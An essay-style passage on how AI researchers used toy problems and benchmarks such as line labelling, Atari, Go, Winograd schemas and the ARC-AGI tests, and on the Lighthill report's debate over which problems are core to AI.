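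Waltz's program listed the possible labels at each corner and deleted any without a match at a neighbouring corner. Deleting one label could rule out others, so the program continued until nothing changed. This usually left very few labellings, often just one, before any search.

The procedure also works on problems that don't involve blocks. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy each need an appointment at 9, 10 or 11, with Ann before Bob and Bob before Cy. Bob can't have 9, because Ann would have no earlier slot, or 11, because Cy would have no later one. He must have 10, so Ann gets 9 and Cy gets 11. This reasoning finds the answer without trying all 27 possible combinations. In 1977 Alan Mackworth published a general treatment of such procedures, now called constraint propagation. Programs use them to draw up timetables and schedules.

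The method for labeling edges was designed to help machines see, but it turned out to be more useful for planning shifts. The labels themselves were much less useful because they require a clean drawing of flat-sided objects, and a program that finds edges in a photograph misses some and marks others that aren't there. Current vision systems learn from images and don't label edges in Huffman's way.

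#### Atari games and Go

DeepMind's DQN used one learning algorithm with the same settings for 49 Atari games, but it trained a separate network for each, and each network could play only its own game. Researchers developed the algorithm further and also used the games to test new algorithms, which took few resources.

A method for training language models developed partly in this way. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues wanted to train a system for goals that nobody could easily write down as a score. They showed people pairs of clips, a second or two long, of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which was better. A network learned to give each clip a score *r* such that the probability of a person preferring clip *a* to clip *b* was

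$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

The agent then learned to earn high scores through reinforcement learning. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The formula is not specific to games or robots, and five years later OpenAI trained its instruction-following model with essentially the same method, using answers instead of clips. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used, was also first tested on simulated robots and Atari games.

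DeepMind reused AlphaZero, the algorithm from Go and chess, more directly in its theorem prover, AlphaProof. AlphaProof keeps the combination of a learned network and tree search, but what remains to be proved replaces the position on the board, and a step of the proof replaces the move. A proof that the checker accepts counts as a win. The change took a lot of work because AlphaZero could practise by playing against itself, while a prover needs problems to practise on. The team used a language model to turn ordinary mathematics into about 80 million formal statements.

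Researchers have also used Go to study how strong systems fail. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, and people could learn the method and use it unaided. The winner of a Go game is indisputable, so this is unusually clear evidence that a system can be far better than people on average and still have weaknesses that a person would not have.

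#### Deep Blue

Deep Blue searched up to 200 million positions a second with the help of 480 special chips. Its designers had built the rules of chess and thousands of features of chess positions into those chips, so nobody could use them for anything else. The 1997 match showed that a machine could beat the world champion, and the team later published a detailed account of how Deep Blue worked, but the basic search method was decades old. IBM promoted the match as a sign of what its large computers could do in areas such as finance and drug research. Those computers were already general-purpose machines, and their usefulness in those areas didn't come from chess research. Deep Blue contributed little outside chess except publicity and techniques for other game-playing programs.

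#### Watson

The methods used in IBM's Watson were more applicable to other fields. For each *Jeopardy!* clue, Watson generated many possible answers, searched a large text collection for evidence, scored the evidence with more than 100 methods, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Combining many sources of evidence is a sensible general approach to answering questions.

Choosing a cancer treatment is a different kind of problem from answering a *Jeopardy!* clue. A clue has one short answer, usually the title of an encyclopedia article, and IBM had thousands of old clues with correct answers to train Watson on. A doctor has to choose a treatment based on long, untidy records, specialists may disagree about the choice, and its result may not be clear for years. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and ended it without using the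 system to treat patients. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York supplied much of the training for a separate product, Watson for Oncology, partly with invented patients. The health news site STAT reported in 2018 that internal IBM documents described some of that product's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect.

IBM's Watson did not always do badly in medicine. In a study of 638 breast cancer cases in Bangalore, its recommendations agreed with those of the hospital's specialists 93% of the time. But this doesn't show that patients did any better, and Watson's success at *Jeopardy!* had given no reason to expect even that much agreement. Its name and reputation carried over to medicine more easily than its method did. IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022.

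### What the successful transfers had in common

In the successful cases, researchers could state what they had learned without mentioning the toy problem. For example, constraint propagation needs a set of decisions, options for each, and rules about which options fit together. Preference learning needs pairs of results and a person who can compare them. Requiring such a statement resembles McCarthy's demand that a paper identify a mechanism. A reader can check whether a paper meets this requirement before anyone has tried the method on other problems.

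The new problem also has to supply whatever the method relies on. AlphaZero's method needs a reliable signal of success and an easy way to make many attempts. Both are available when a computer can check proofs, but not when doctors treat cancer. The toy problem also must not have left out the difficulty that matters in the new setting. Line labelling assumed perfect line drawings, so it worked poorly on photographs, but constraint propagation, the technique behind it, still worked for making timetables.

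Such features are easy to find after the fact. These cases are famous because they conspicuously succeeded or failed, and there are so few of them that many other explanations would fit as well. Nearly every AI algorithm was first tested on a small problem, so toy problems will always look productive if we start from the successful algorithms and trace them back. Thousands of forgotten toy problems may have had the same features and produced nothing useful.

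The programs in Michie's survey are a slightly fairer sample, because he chose them in 1973 without knowing what would become of them. Researchers took lasting ideas from STRIPS, from line labelling, and from Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which learned to play better than Samuel and anticipated later reinforcement learning. DENDRAL helped start work on expert systems, which proved useful but brittle. Michie also discussed three programs that answered questions or held conversations in English, including SHRDLU, but current language models use almost nothing from any of them. This is a respectable record for such early work, but Michie picked programs that were already prominent, so the success rate for ordinary toy problems is probably lower.

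## Small problems used to measure progress

Researchers also use small problems as tests. To measure progress towards general intelligence, a test has to separate two groups of systems. Those that have made such progress should usually pass, and those that haven't should usually fail. If *G* means that a system has made real progress, Bayes' rule gives the odds of *G* after a pass:

$$\frac{P(G\mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not }G\mid \text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid G)}{P(\text{pass}\mid \text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}$$

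Suppose one new system in ten has made real progress, and 90% of those systems pass a test. If only 5% of the other systems pass, passing raises the probability that a system has made real progress from 10% to 67%. Now suppose somebody works out how to write a special-purpose program for the test, and 60% of the other systems pass. Passing then raises the probability only to 14%, although the questions haven't changed.

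A test can also be too hard to be useful. If only 10% of systems with real progress pass, and 5% of other systems do, a failure lowers a 10% probability that a system has made real progress to about 9.5%.

Narrow programs may be able to pass ASI-Bench, a recent benchmark of 60 research tasks in 11 scientific fields. Its makers wanted to test abilities that they think artificial superintelligence requires. In November 2026 the Swedish company Unizen AI announced a score of 79.9 out of 100 at the level where agents get only an objective and the data. The best of 18 combinations of language model and agent had scored 51.6. Unizen AI used no language model and ran the whole benchmark on a laptop for about 20 cents, but it used models built specifically for each task. The company scored itself, so the result is unofficial. Even if it is correct, it is little evidence that the same software could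 handle a new task.

### Why partial progress may be hard to measure

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, discussed several such tests, including making coffee in an unfamiliar American house and learning an arbitrary video game by playing it. For each test, some AGI researchers thought only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others thought a clever narrow program probably could. Settling the matter would require many people to try hard for a long time.

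Goertzel and Wigmore suspect that the difficulty lies in general intelligence itself, which they suppose needs several parts working together, such as different kinds of memory that each learn in their own way. In their simplified example, a system with all ten parts reaches human level, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six may hardly be able to do anything. They also suppose that for any given task, somebody could build a program that is simpler than the six-part system and does the task better. They call this combination "tricky cognitive synergy".

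The second assumption has some support from engineering. A part that must work with nine others is probably harder to build than a part that does one job alone, because it needs more flexibility. Goertzel and Wigmore found this in their own AGI project, OpenCog.

If both assumptions are right, an unfinished AGI loses to some narrow program on every intermediate test. In the coffee test, for instance, a robot with a catalogue of coffee machines and a map of typical kitchens might do better than an AGI that is 60% complete.

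Readers of the post suggested ways around the problem, and Goertzel found a difficulty with each. One was to combine many tests, but he replied that the ranking of systems would then depend on how the tests were weighted. Another was to require a record of how the system had learned its skills, but he answered that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually. He also rejected a prize for compressing text, because people could make small gains by adjusting existing compression programs, large gains might need something like a human mind, and there might be nothing feasible in between.

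The hypothesis predicts that general systems will lose to narrower programs at particular tasks until they are nearly complete. The strong form of the hypothesis looks wrong. General language models had mixed results against specialised systems in 2020, but they have since overtaken those systems at translation, and o3 beat a specialised design at contest programming. These models were still far from complete by most definitions. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for storing new memories.

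A defender could reply that language models are something other than unfinished AGIs and just happen to cover many tasks. Goertzel's later writing on them suggests this view. This reply preserves the hypothesis, but the defender then needs a way to recognise an unfinished AGI other than by its poor results.

A defender could also say that the right comparison is with the best narrow program anyone could build, and that the specialised systems of 2020 were not the best possible. Unizen AI's result would be an example. This is a fair reading of Goertzel and Wigmore, but it makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because nobody can examine every possible program. A weaker and more plausible claim is that some abilities appear only once several parts are in place, so progress on the parts may not show up in test scores for a while.

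Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI researchers shouldn't worry too much about producing impressive intermediate results, since two-thirds of an AGI may be no more use than two-thirds of a brain. But a project that is getting nowhere can make the same argument. If good and hopeless projects both produce weak results, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, so the results barely help a funder distinguish them, and the funder has to judge them on theory alone. Goertzel and Wigmore said they would love to have a rigorous test, and they offered the argument only as a possible explanation.

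### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The Winograd Schema Challenge, which the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed around 2010, is one of the most carefully designed tests. He based it on an example from Winograd's thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of why officials refuse permits to tell who "they" are.

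The challenge used many such pairs, with one sentence from each chosen at random, which keeps simple tricks from working. For example, a program that always picks the nearest noun will be right for one sentence of a pair and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average, while people score about 95%.

Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve from word associations. His rules exclude a sentence about a racing car passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. The rules made good pairs hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 285 sentences.

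At first, the test seemed hard for AI systems to beat. Six systems entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best got 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun questions. Most entrants had used hand-built knowledge that covered the published examples but not the new ones.

Systems then solved most of the challenge within months. According to Kocijan and colleagues, one system reached 72.5% in May 2019 and another reached 90.1% that November. Both used large pre-trained language models. One way to use such a model is to replace "they" with each candidate and see which version the model gives a higher probability. Developers then fine-tuned the models on similar sentences. For the 90.1% system, they used about 44,000 sentences written by paid online workers, many of which broke Levesque's rules.

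Some of the original sentences were also easier than they looked. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 in common use. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Word association is enough to pick the roof, because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. Yanai Elazar and colleagues later changed the training and scoring to remove such clues, and the language models' scores dropped significantly.

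Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had predicted this in an email to Davis in February 2011. He liked Winograd's example but considered it one type among thousands. He feared that a prize would attract very smart engineers who would find clever tricks for this narrow task without working on language understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could solve this sort of problem with the right resources, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the 72.5% system.

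Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and two other people involved in the challenge, concluded that it had been a poor proxy for the ability researchers care about. They had given no solid argument that a program able to resolve the pronouns would have common sense in general. They had also assumed that because people use common sense for the task, a machine would have to. And the sentences covered only a small part of common sense, with almost nothing about what one person knows of another's beliefs or how flexible things like wool behave.

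They also concluded that multiple-choice tests are easy to mark, but that programs can more easily pass them without the ability being tested. Asking programs to explain their answers would have made the test more convincing, but nobody had a clear way to mark the explanations.

They added that solving such sentences was "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards reliable common sense. That was reasonable given the scores, but it now looks too pessimistic, because later models of the same kind answer ordinary common-sense questions easily. The 2019 result was poor evidence that the systems that passed had common sense, but the method behind them turned out to be very promising. Nobody could have known this from the score, because a program full of tricks might have scored just as well.

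### Errors in benchmarks

A benchmark can also mislead if some of its questions or answers are wrong. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model changes the code to fix each problem, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI had software engineers vet the problems in 2024, and AI companies then widely used the benchmark to compare their models.

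In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring details that the problem description never mentioned. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The flawed tests make models look worse than they are and prior exposure makes them look better, so correcting a score requires knowing the size of both effects. The benchmark's tests also accept some inadequate code, since METR's maintainers would have rejected much of the code that passed.

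OpenAI said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It audited that one too in 2026. OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in how people measure them, but its audits also cast doubt on high scores it had advertised.

Even a benchmark without errors may not measure what its name suggests. In psychology, a test's construct validity is how well it measures the intended ability. An arithmetic problem inside a long story also tests reading, so a wrong answer could come from weak arithmetic or weak reading. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about half of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. About 27% of the benchmarks relied on convenient material, such as existing exams, and only 16% of the papers used statistical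 tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. A claim that one model "reasons" better than another may therefore depend on an unclear definition of reasoning and a difference in scores that could be due to chance.

### Chollet's definition and the first ARC test

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, started from a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula amounts to

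$$\text{intelligence}\approx\underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left(\frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge}+\text{experience}}\right)$$

If two people with the same background reach the same standard in chess, one after ten lessons and the other after a hundred, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Chollet expressed the quantities using the lengths of computer programs, which nobody can calculate exactly, so he also built a practical test.

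Intelligence has also been defined in other ways. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six kinds of definition, including those based on learning efficiency, and prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. Someone who agrees with Chen has less reason to treat Chollet's test as the main measure of progress.

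The test, originally called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, then a new input grid. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the new output exactly. In a simple task, the rule might be to turn the largest of several grey shapes red. The rules involve only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each task has a different rule, so memorising answers doesn't help.

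General language models scored very low at first, with GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at about 5% in 2024. Special-purpose programs did better. In a 2020 contest, the winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks, and the entries together solved 49%. They all searched through enormous numbers of combinations of simple grid operations, so a narrow method with little use elsewhere could solve about half the hidden tasks.

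In December 2024 a test version of o3 scored 75.7%, and it scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. It had trained on some of the public tasks, but so had many of the contest programs. By 2026 the best general models scored close to 100%.

Narrow solvers have also become cheaper. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that trained only on ARC puzzles, for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks, far more than GPT-4o solved in its own test, but nobody would expect it to do other tasks, such as writing an email. An ARC score is much stronger evidence of general intelligence when it comes from a system built for other purposes.

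### ARC-AGI-2

Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 with tasks chosen to resist brute-force search. Vakde's network scored 7% on it. People also found it harder than the first version, averaging about 60% in early tests. However, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that untrained people could solve every task.

ARC Prize also reports the cost of each task, since a system that tries millions of answers isn't efficient in Chollet's sense. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize (2025). A year later the best score was 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), says its system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

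This is a large improvement on a test designed to be hard to cheat. But the winning system was a contest entry, so the result is stronger evidence about methods for such puzzles than about general intelligence. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report that even a purely symbolic program, with no neural network, scored 13.33% on the public tasks using 30 seconds of ordinary computing per task.

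### ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with small games, all of which people can solve. At each step the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of allowed actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment to learn what its actions do, guess what counts as winning, and plan.

The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people took when they first played the game. A score of 100% means the system completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best score verified by ARC Prize rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July.

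On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes each observation to the model and returns its action to the game. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long sessions so they still fit.

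Astra also used different amounts of reasoning for the two headline scores, but that explains little of the gap. At the reasoning setting where it scored 99.9% with the adapter, it scored 54.8% with the Standard harness. At the setting where it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, it scored 98.6% with the adapter.

Playing under the Standard harness is a bit like solving a puzzle over several days with only your notes to remind you what you were thinking. OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing histories tripled the scores of its earlier model, GPT-5.6. In one game, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Some of the very low scores from the spring and summer therefore reflected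 the harness as well as the models.

The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so the lower score is better for comparing models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that many researchers criticised the 99.9% score because it depended on OpenAI's proprietary software. The higher score seems more relevant to whether a complete AI system can learn an unfamiliar game, because the adapter supplies memory but, as ARC Prize describes it, no hints about the games, and people also remember their recent thoughts.

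Other harnesses give the model more help. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. They report a score of about 99% without changing the models themselves, but they used public games that developers can study in advance. They also reran the games with weaker scores using a second model and kept the better score, and ARC Prize has not verified the result. People supplied some of the method for learning a new game. Astra seems to need less of that help, since ARC Prize observed it turning games into logical rules and inventing its own shorthand for planning. One contest team, Tufa Labs, found that hand-built tools made its system worse and that better underlying models helped more, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026).

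Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the score is based only on what happens inside the game, while Chollet's formula divides by all of a system's experience. A language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and outsiders don't know how many similar games Astra's developers used in training. Astra can learn these games quickly, but it may have needed an enormous amount of preparation to do so.

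The gap between harnesses has persisted. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on the Standard harness, 81.2%. These figures come from a small news site's account of the foundation's December results.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It uses each test to look for a remaining gap and doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of AGI. It took about five years for a general model to do well on ARC-AGI-1, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in just over five months, at least with the more generous harness. A low score on a test that ordinary people can pass did show something the models of the time couldn't do under those conditions,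 though sceptics can fairly complain that each new version changes the standard.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones. Invention will be harder to score than a coloured grid, which is either right or wrong. A similar difficulty arose over whether to ask for explanations in the Winograd challenge.

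## How a view of intelligence decides which problems are core

A test can measure progress only towards a chosen goal, and AI researchers have never agreed on the goal. They argued about it openly in the 1973 exchange over Lighthill's survey. Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories, which largely determined which work looked worth funding.

### Lighthill's categories and the replies

In Lighthill's scheme, advanced automation covered useful jobs for machines, such as reading handwriting, translating, or working out the structure of a molecule. Computer studies of the central nervous system covered models of the brain and mind that researchers could compare with experiments. He thought both had clear aims. He put everything else in a "bridge" between them, which he called building robots. He used "robot" to mean an automatic device that mimicked some human abilities without doing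 a useful job, so the category included chess programs and Winograd's SHRDLU as well as mechanical hands.

Lighthill valued this work mainly for what it could contribute to automation and to the study of the brain. By that standard, a chess program, which earns no money and isn't a model of anyone's brain, matters only if engineers or biologists can use what it reveals about problem solving in general. Lighthill thought engineers and biologists had gained little, a verdict that nearly follows from his standard. He forecast that AI would split up over the next 25 years, as each successful branch moved closer to the field that used it.

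The categories were also hard to apply. Michie complained that Lighthill had put computer chess in the bridge category but robot parcel-packing under automation. McCarthy, reviewing the same report, thought chess came under automation.

Sutherland kept the letter B, Lighthill's label for the bridge, but made it stand for "basic research". In his view, this research had its own aim of finding the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour and the principles behind them. For example, people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. Someone who models the human mind has to reproduce that limit, but Sutherland's basic researcher can treat it as an accident of the brain and ask how intelligence might work without it. He considered this work the centre of the field, and argued that automation and brain research would run short of ideas and trained people if the council stopped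 funding it.

McCarthy thought the scheme left out the field's main science. He pointed to difficulties that animals, people and machines share because they live in the same world. Each must pick out the relevant facts from everything it knows, and divide a problem into parts that it can think about almost separately. On this view, those are the core problems, even if a solution makes no money and resembles nothing in the brain.

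Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who led a theoretical psychology group at Edinburgh, mostly sided with Lighthill. He agreed that the main reason to study AI was to learn about human thought, but wanted researchers to study the mind's software more than its hardware. He saw the central problem as how people represent and use their knowledge, and proposed the name "cognitive science" for the subject. Needham thought the term "artificial intelligence" was too vague for a council to have a policy on it.

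Lighthill, Longuet-Higgins and Sutherland valued the same program, SHRDLU, for different reasons. Lighthill thought it mattered most to the psychology of language. Longuet-Higgins called it a working model of how people understand sentences, and the most impressive result in AI to date. Sutherland saw it as a neat combination of techniques from ten years of basic research. They agreed fairly well about what the program did, so more experiments with it would not have settled their disagreement.

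### What the report did to British AI

In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Bundy (2019), who had joined the University of Edinburgh in 1971, recalls that the report led to a drastic cut in AI funding across the world. This is the strongest claim about its effects. A preface to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes damage only in Britain, where academics and funders suffered a massive loss of confidence in AI that lasted almost a decade, although some research continued. The next big British effort grew out of a meeting in September 1982 and became part of the Alvey Programme, a government scheme for computing research.

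The report was one of several causes. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was already worried in the early 1970s that British AI wasn't delivering its promised results. Edinburgh, which had one of the two main groups, was also struggling with internal conflicts, and the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's team to a separate department.

The report may also have been less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council steered him at the outset. Lighthill spent 39 working days on the report and claimed £491.40 for them. Throughout his career he had believed that the best research stays close to practical problems, and he brought that belief to the report. Agar also found it ironic that Lighthill's three categories closely resemble the picture of the field in Michie's own report to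 the council, from the mid-1960s. Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a question mark on the bar between them. Agar thinks the resemblance is so close that Lighthill must have taken his categories from Michie.

Lam (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, explains how Lighthill's report could still have had a large effect. Lam, a former civil servant, had once served on a research funding board and a jury during the same period. Both were full of sensible people who didn't know what to think and were grateful to anyone with a strong opinion. He thought the report had influenced people in the same way, especially the great majority who had never read it. They knew only that it was against AI, which was enough to settle decisions that might otherwise have gone either way.

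Lam's account seems the most plausible for Britain, because it explains why a report with no costed recommendations mattered so much to a council that already had doubts. Bundy's worldwide claim is harder to accept, because American research faced funding pressures that would have existed without Lighthill. American funders had cut back on machine translation after a critical review in 1966, and from 1969 Congress pressed the Defense Department, the main American sponsor of AI, to pay only for research with a military use.

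Lighthill's forecasts held up fairly well for a while, and in 1990 Lam judged them right more often than wrong. Machines could read print, as he had expected, and mostly couldn't read handwriting. Machine translation had done better than he predicted. The European Commission was using Systran, a system that owed little to AI. It once translated "satellite channel" for Lam as "Manche de satellite", using the French name for the English Channel.

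### The researchers who wanted the original goal back

Lighthill's forecast that AI would split up largely came true. He had expected this to make the research healthier, but Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson regard it as a loss. They argue that both AI and cognitive science began with a deep interest in intelligence, then narrowed their focus until they had nearly abandoned the subject.

The AGI community formed around that complaint. It took its name from a collection of papers that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began to assemble in 2001. According to Wang, about 40 researchers came to a workshop in 2006. They disagreed about what AGI was and how to build it, but agreed that researchers should study intelligence as a whole. Mainstream AI researchers mostly rejected this approach at the time, so the AGI community started its own conferences in 2008 and journal in 2009.

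They also had a practical reason to leave. To get into a mainstream conference, a paper usually has to report a better result on a known task. If Goertzel and Wigmore are right that an unfinished general system will lose to some narrow program on every such task, its builders can't meet that requirement for years. The drawback of leaving was that outsiders had fewer chances to compare AGI designs with the best ordinary methods.

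#### The core AGI hypothesis

In a 2014 survey, Goertzel described the core AGI hypothesis, which he thought nearly everyone in the AGI community accepted. It holds that building systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is qualitatively different from building narrow ones. The hypothesis doesn't favour any one design, and the survey covers symbolic systems, systems in which intelligence is supposed to emerge from many simple parts, mixtures of the two, and mathematical ideals.

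The hypothesis's predictions depend on how a reader interprets "qualitatively different". It could mean that nobody will get a general system by combining narrow ones. The history of language models supports this reading, since nobody made them by joining a translation system to a coding system. It could also mean that a general system needs different ingredients from narrow ones. Language models are evidence against this reading, since several of their ingredients came from work on narrow AI.

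Goertzel argued in 2023 that language models have the scope but not the generalisation, so they don't bear on the hypothesis. Language models' later results on unfamiliar games make that argument harder to defend. But the hypothesis has no threshold for strong generalisation, so its supporters can always say that a system doesn't generalise strongly enough.

#### Two objections to AGI research

Wang lists eight common objections that he and Goertzel answered after the 2006 workshop. Some are about whether AGI is possible or dangerous, and two are directly relevant to what researchers should work on.

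One objection to general systems is that they are worse than special ones. This is often true for a single, fixed task, and there is a mathematical reason to expect some trade-off. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method can be better on some problems only by being worse on others. Wang and Goertzel accepted that a special tool usually wins at its own job, but argued that general systems are useful for jobs nobody has made a tool for, and that they can use special tools, as a person does.

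The economics also depend on how many jobs there are. Suppose a special program costs *c* to build, while a general system costs *G* at the start and *g* for each job someone adapts it to. The general system is cheaper once the number of jobs exceeds

$$n=\frac{G}{c-g}$$

If a special program costs $100,000, and a general system costs $50 million plus $5,000 per job, the general system is cheaper overall once there are at least 527 jobs. For a company with three jobs, three special programs are cheaper. This comparison assumes that the special programs work just as well as the general system. In translation and contest programming, general models have sometimes done better, so the objection is weaker now than it was in 2006. The theorems don't rule this out, because they average over every conceivable problem, and almost none of those have a learnable pattern.

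The other objection is that ordinary AI already covers AGI, because its researchers together work on every part, including vision, planning and language. The reply is that nobody has designed the parts to work together. Suppose a household robot has an excellent vision program, which reports "cup, 80% likely", and an equally good planner, which accepts only definite facts. Somebody has to decide when 80% is good enough, and the right answer depends on whether the robot is about to wash the object or throw it away. Neither the vision team nor the planning team works on that problem, but it may be a core problem for someone who aims at AGI.

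### Five targets and the game of Go

AGI researchers also disagree with one another. Wang's explanation is that they all copy human intelligence, but at different levels of description. He distinguishes five targets: the structure of the brain, human behaviour, the capability to solve hard problems, a set of mental functions, and a general principle of rationality. The game of Go is a convenient example because DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016.

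For a researcher who aims at capability, AlphaGo was a success. The core problems are the hard tasks that people can do and machines can't, so after Go the researcher moves on to another one. Wang puts AlphaGo and Watson under this approach. He sees it as weak because no particular problem defines intelligence and special solutions lack flexibility. He leaves both programs off his list of AGI projects.

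A researcher who aims at human behaviour wants a program that plays as people do. AlphaGo began that way, when DeepMind trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, and it got 57% of them right. But in the second game against Lee, AlphaGo made a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake and later admired it, but by the standard of human behaviour it was a failure, and so is a program that never gets tired or overconfident. On this view, the core problems include conversation, and the classic measure is the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages.

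Someone who aims to copy the brain's structure would be more interested in a simulated patch of cortex that slowly learned to surround a few stones in Go. It could lose every game and still be progress if it learned the way real neurons do. For them, the core problem is finding out which details of the brain matter, and Wang warns that some may be impossible or unnecessary to copy.

Researchers who aim to reproduce mental functions care less about whether a program wins at Go than about what else it can do. A person who plays Go can learn the rules from a friend's explanation, remember last week's game, notice that an opponent is setting a trap, and say afterwards why a move was bad. AlphaGo had a form of perception and a form of planning, but it could not take advice. These researchers try to get memory, reasoning, learning and language to work in one system, and the hard part is connecting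 them.

The most abstract target is a principle that says what any intelligent system should do. AIXI, a mathematical model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an example. Put in front of a Go board, AIXI wouldn't need the rules. It would consider every computer program that could be producing what it observes, drop those that don't match its observations so far, and give each remaining program *q* the weight

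$$w(q)=2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another counts 1,024 times less, so simple explanations dominate. AIXI then chooses the move with the highest expected reward over the weighted programs. No computer can carry this out exactly, even in principle, because the calculation never finishes. The core problem for followers of this approach is how to come close with limited time and memory.

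Wang designed his own system, NARS, on the assumption that a system never has enough knowledge or time. When playing Go, it would have to move before finishing its analysis, and might have to deal with an unrelated question during the game. A supporter of this approach would care little about its Go rating, but would want to know whether its play improved over the next month.

The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence* takes the related position that the mark of general intelligence is the ability to acquire and improve skills, not the number of skills a system already has. Chollet later turned this idea into a formula. The paper also applies the idea to animals. On that view, a system without language could have general intelligence, and language would not be a core problem.

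Wang believes that the best way to reach one target is usually a poor way to reach the others. Language models are a partial exception. He classes ChatGPT under behaviour, since such models learn by imitating what people write, but imitation also produced a lot of capability and some mental functions, such as planning and explanation. The targets still sometimes require different methods, since developers who wanted correct answers had to go beyond imitation. This progress also does little to explain how the brain works.

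### Joining parts, designing a whole, or growing one method

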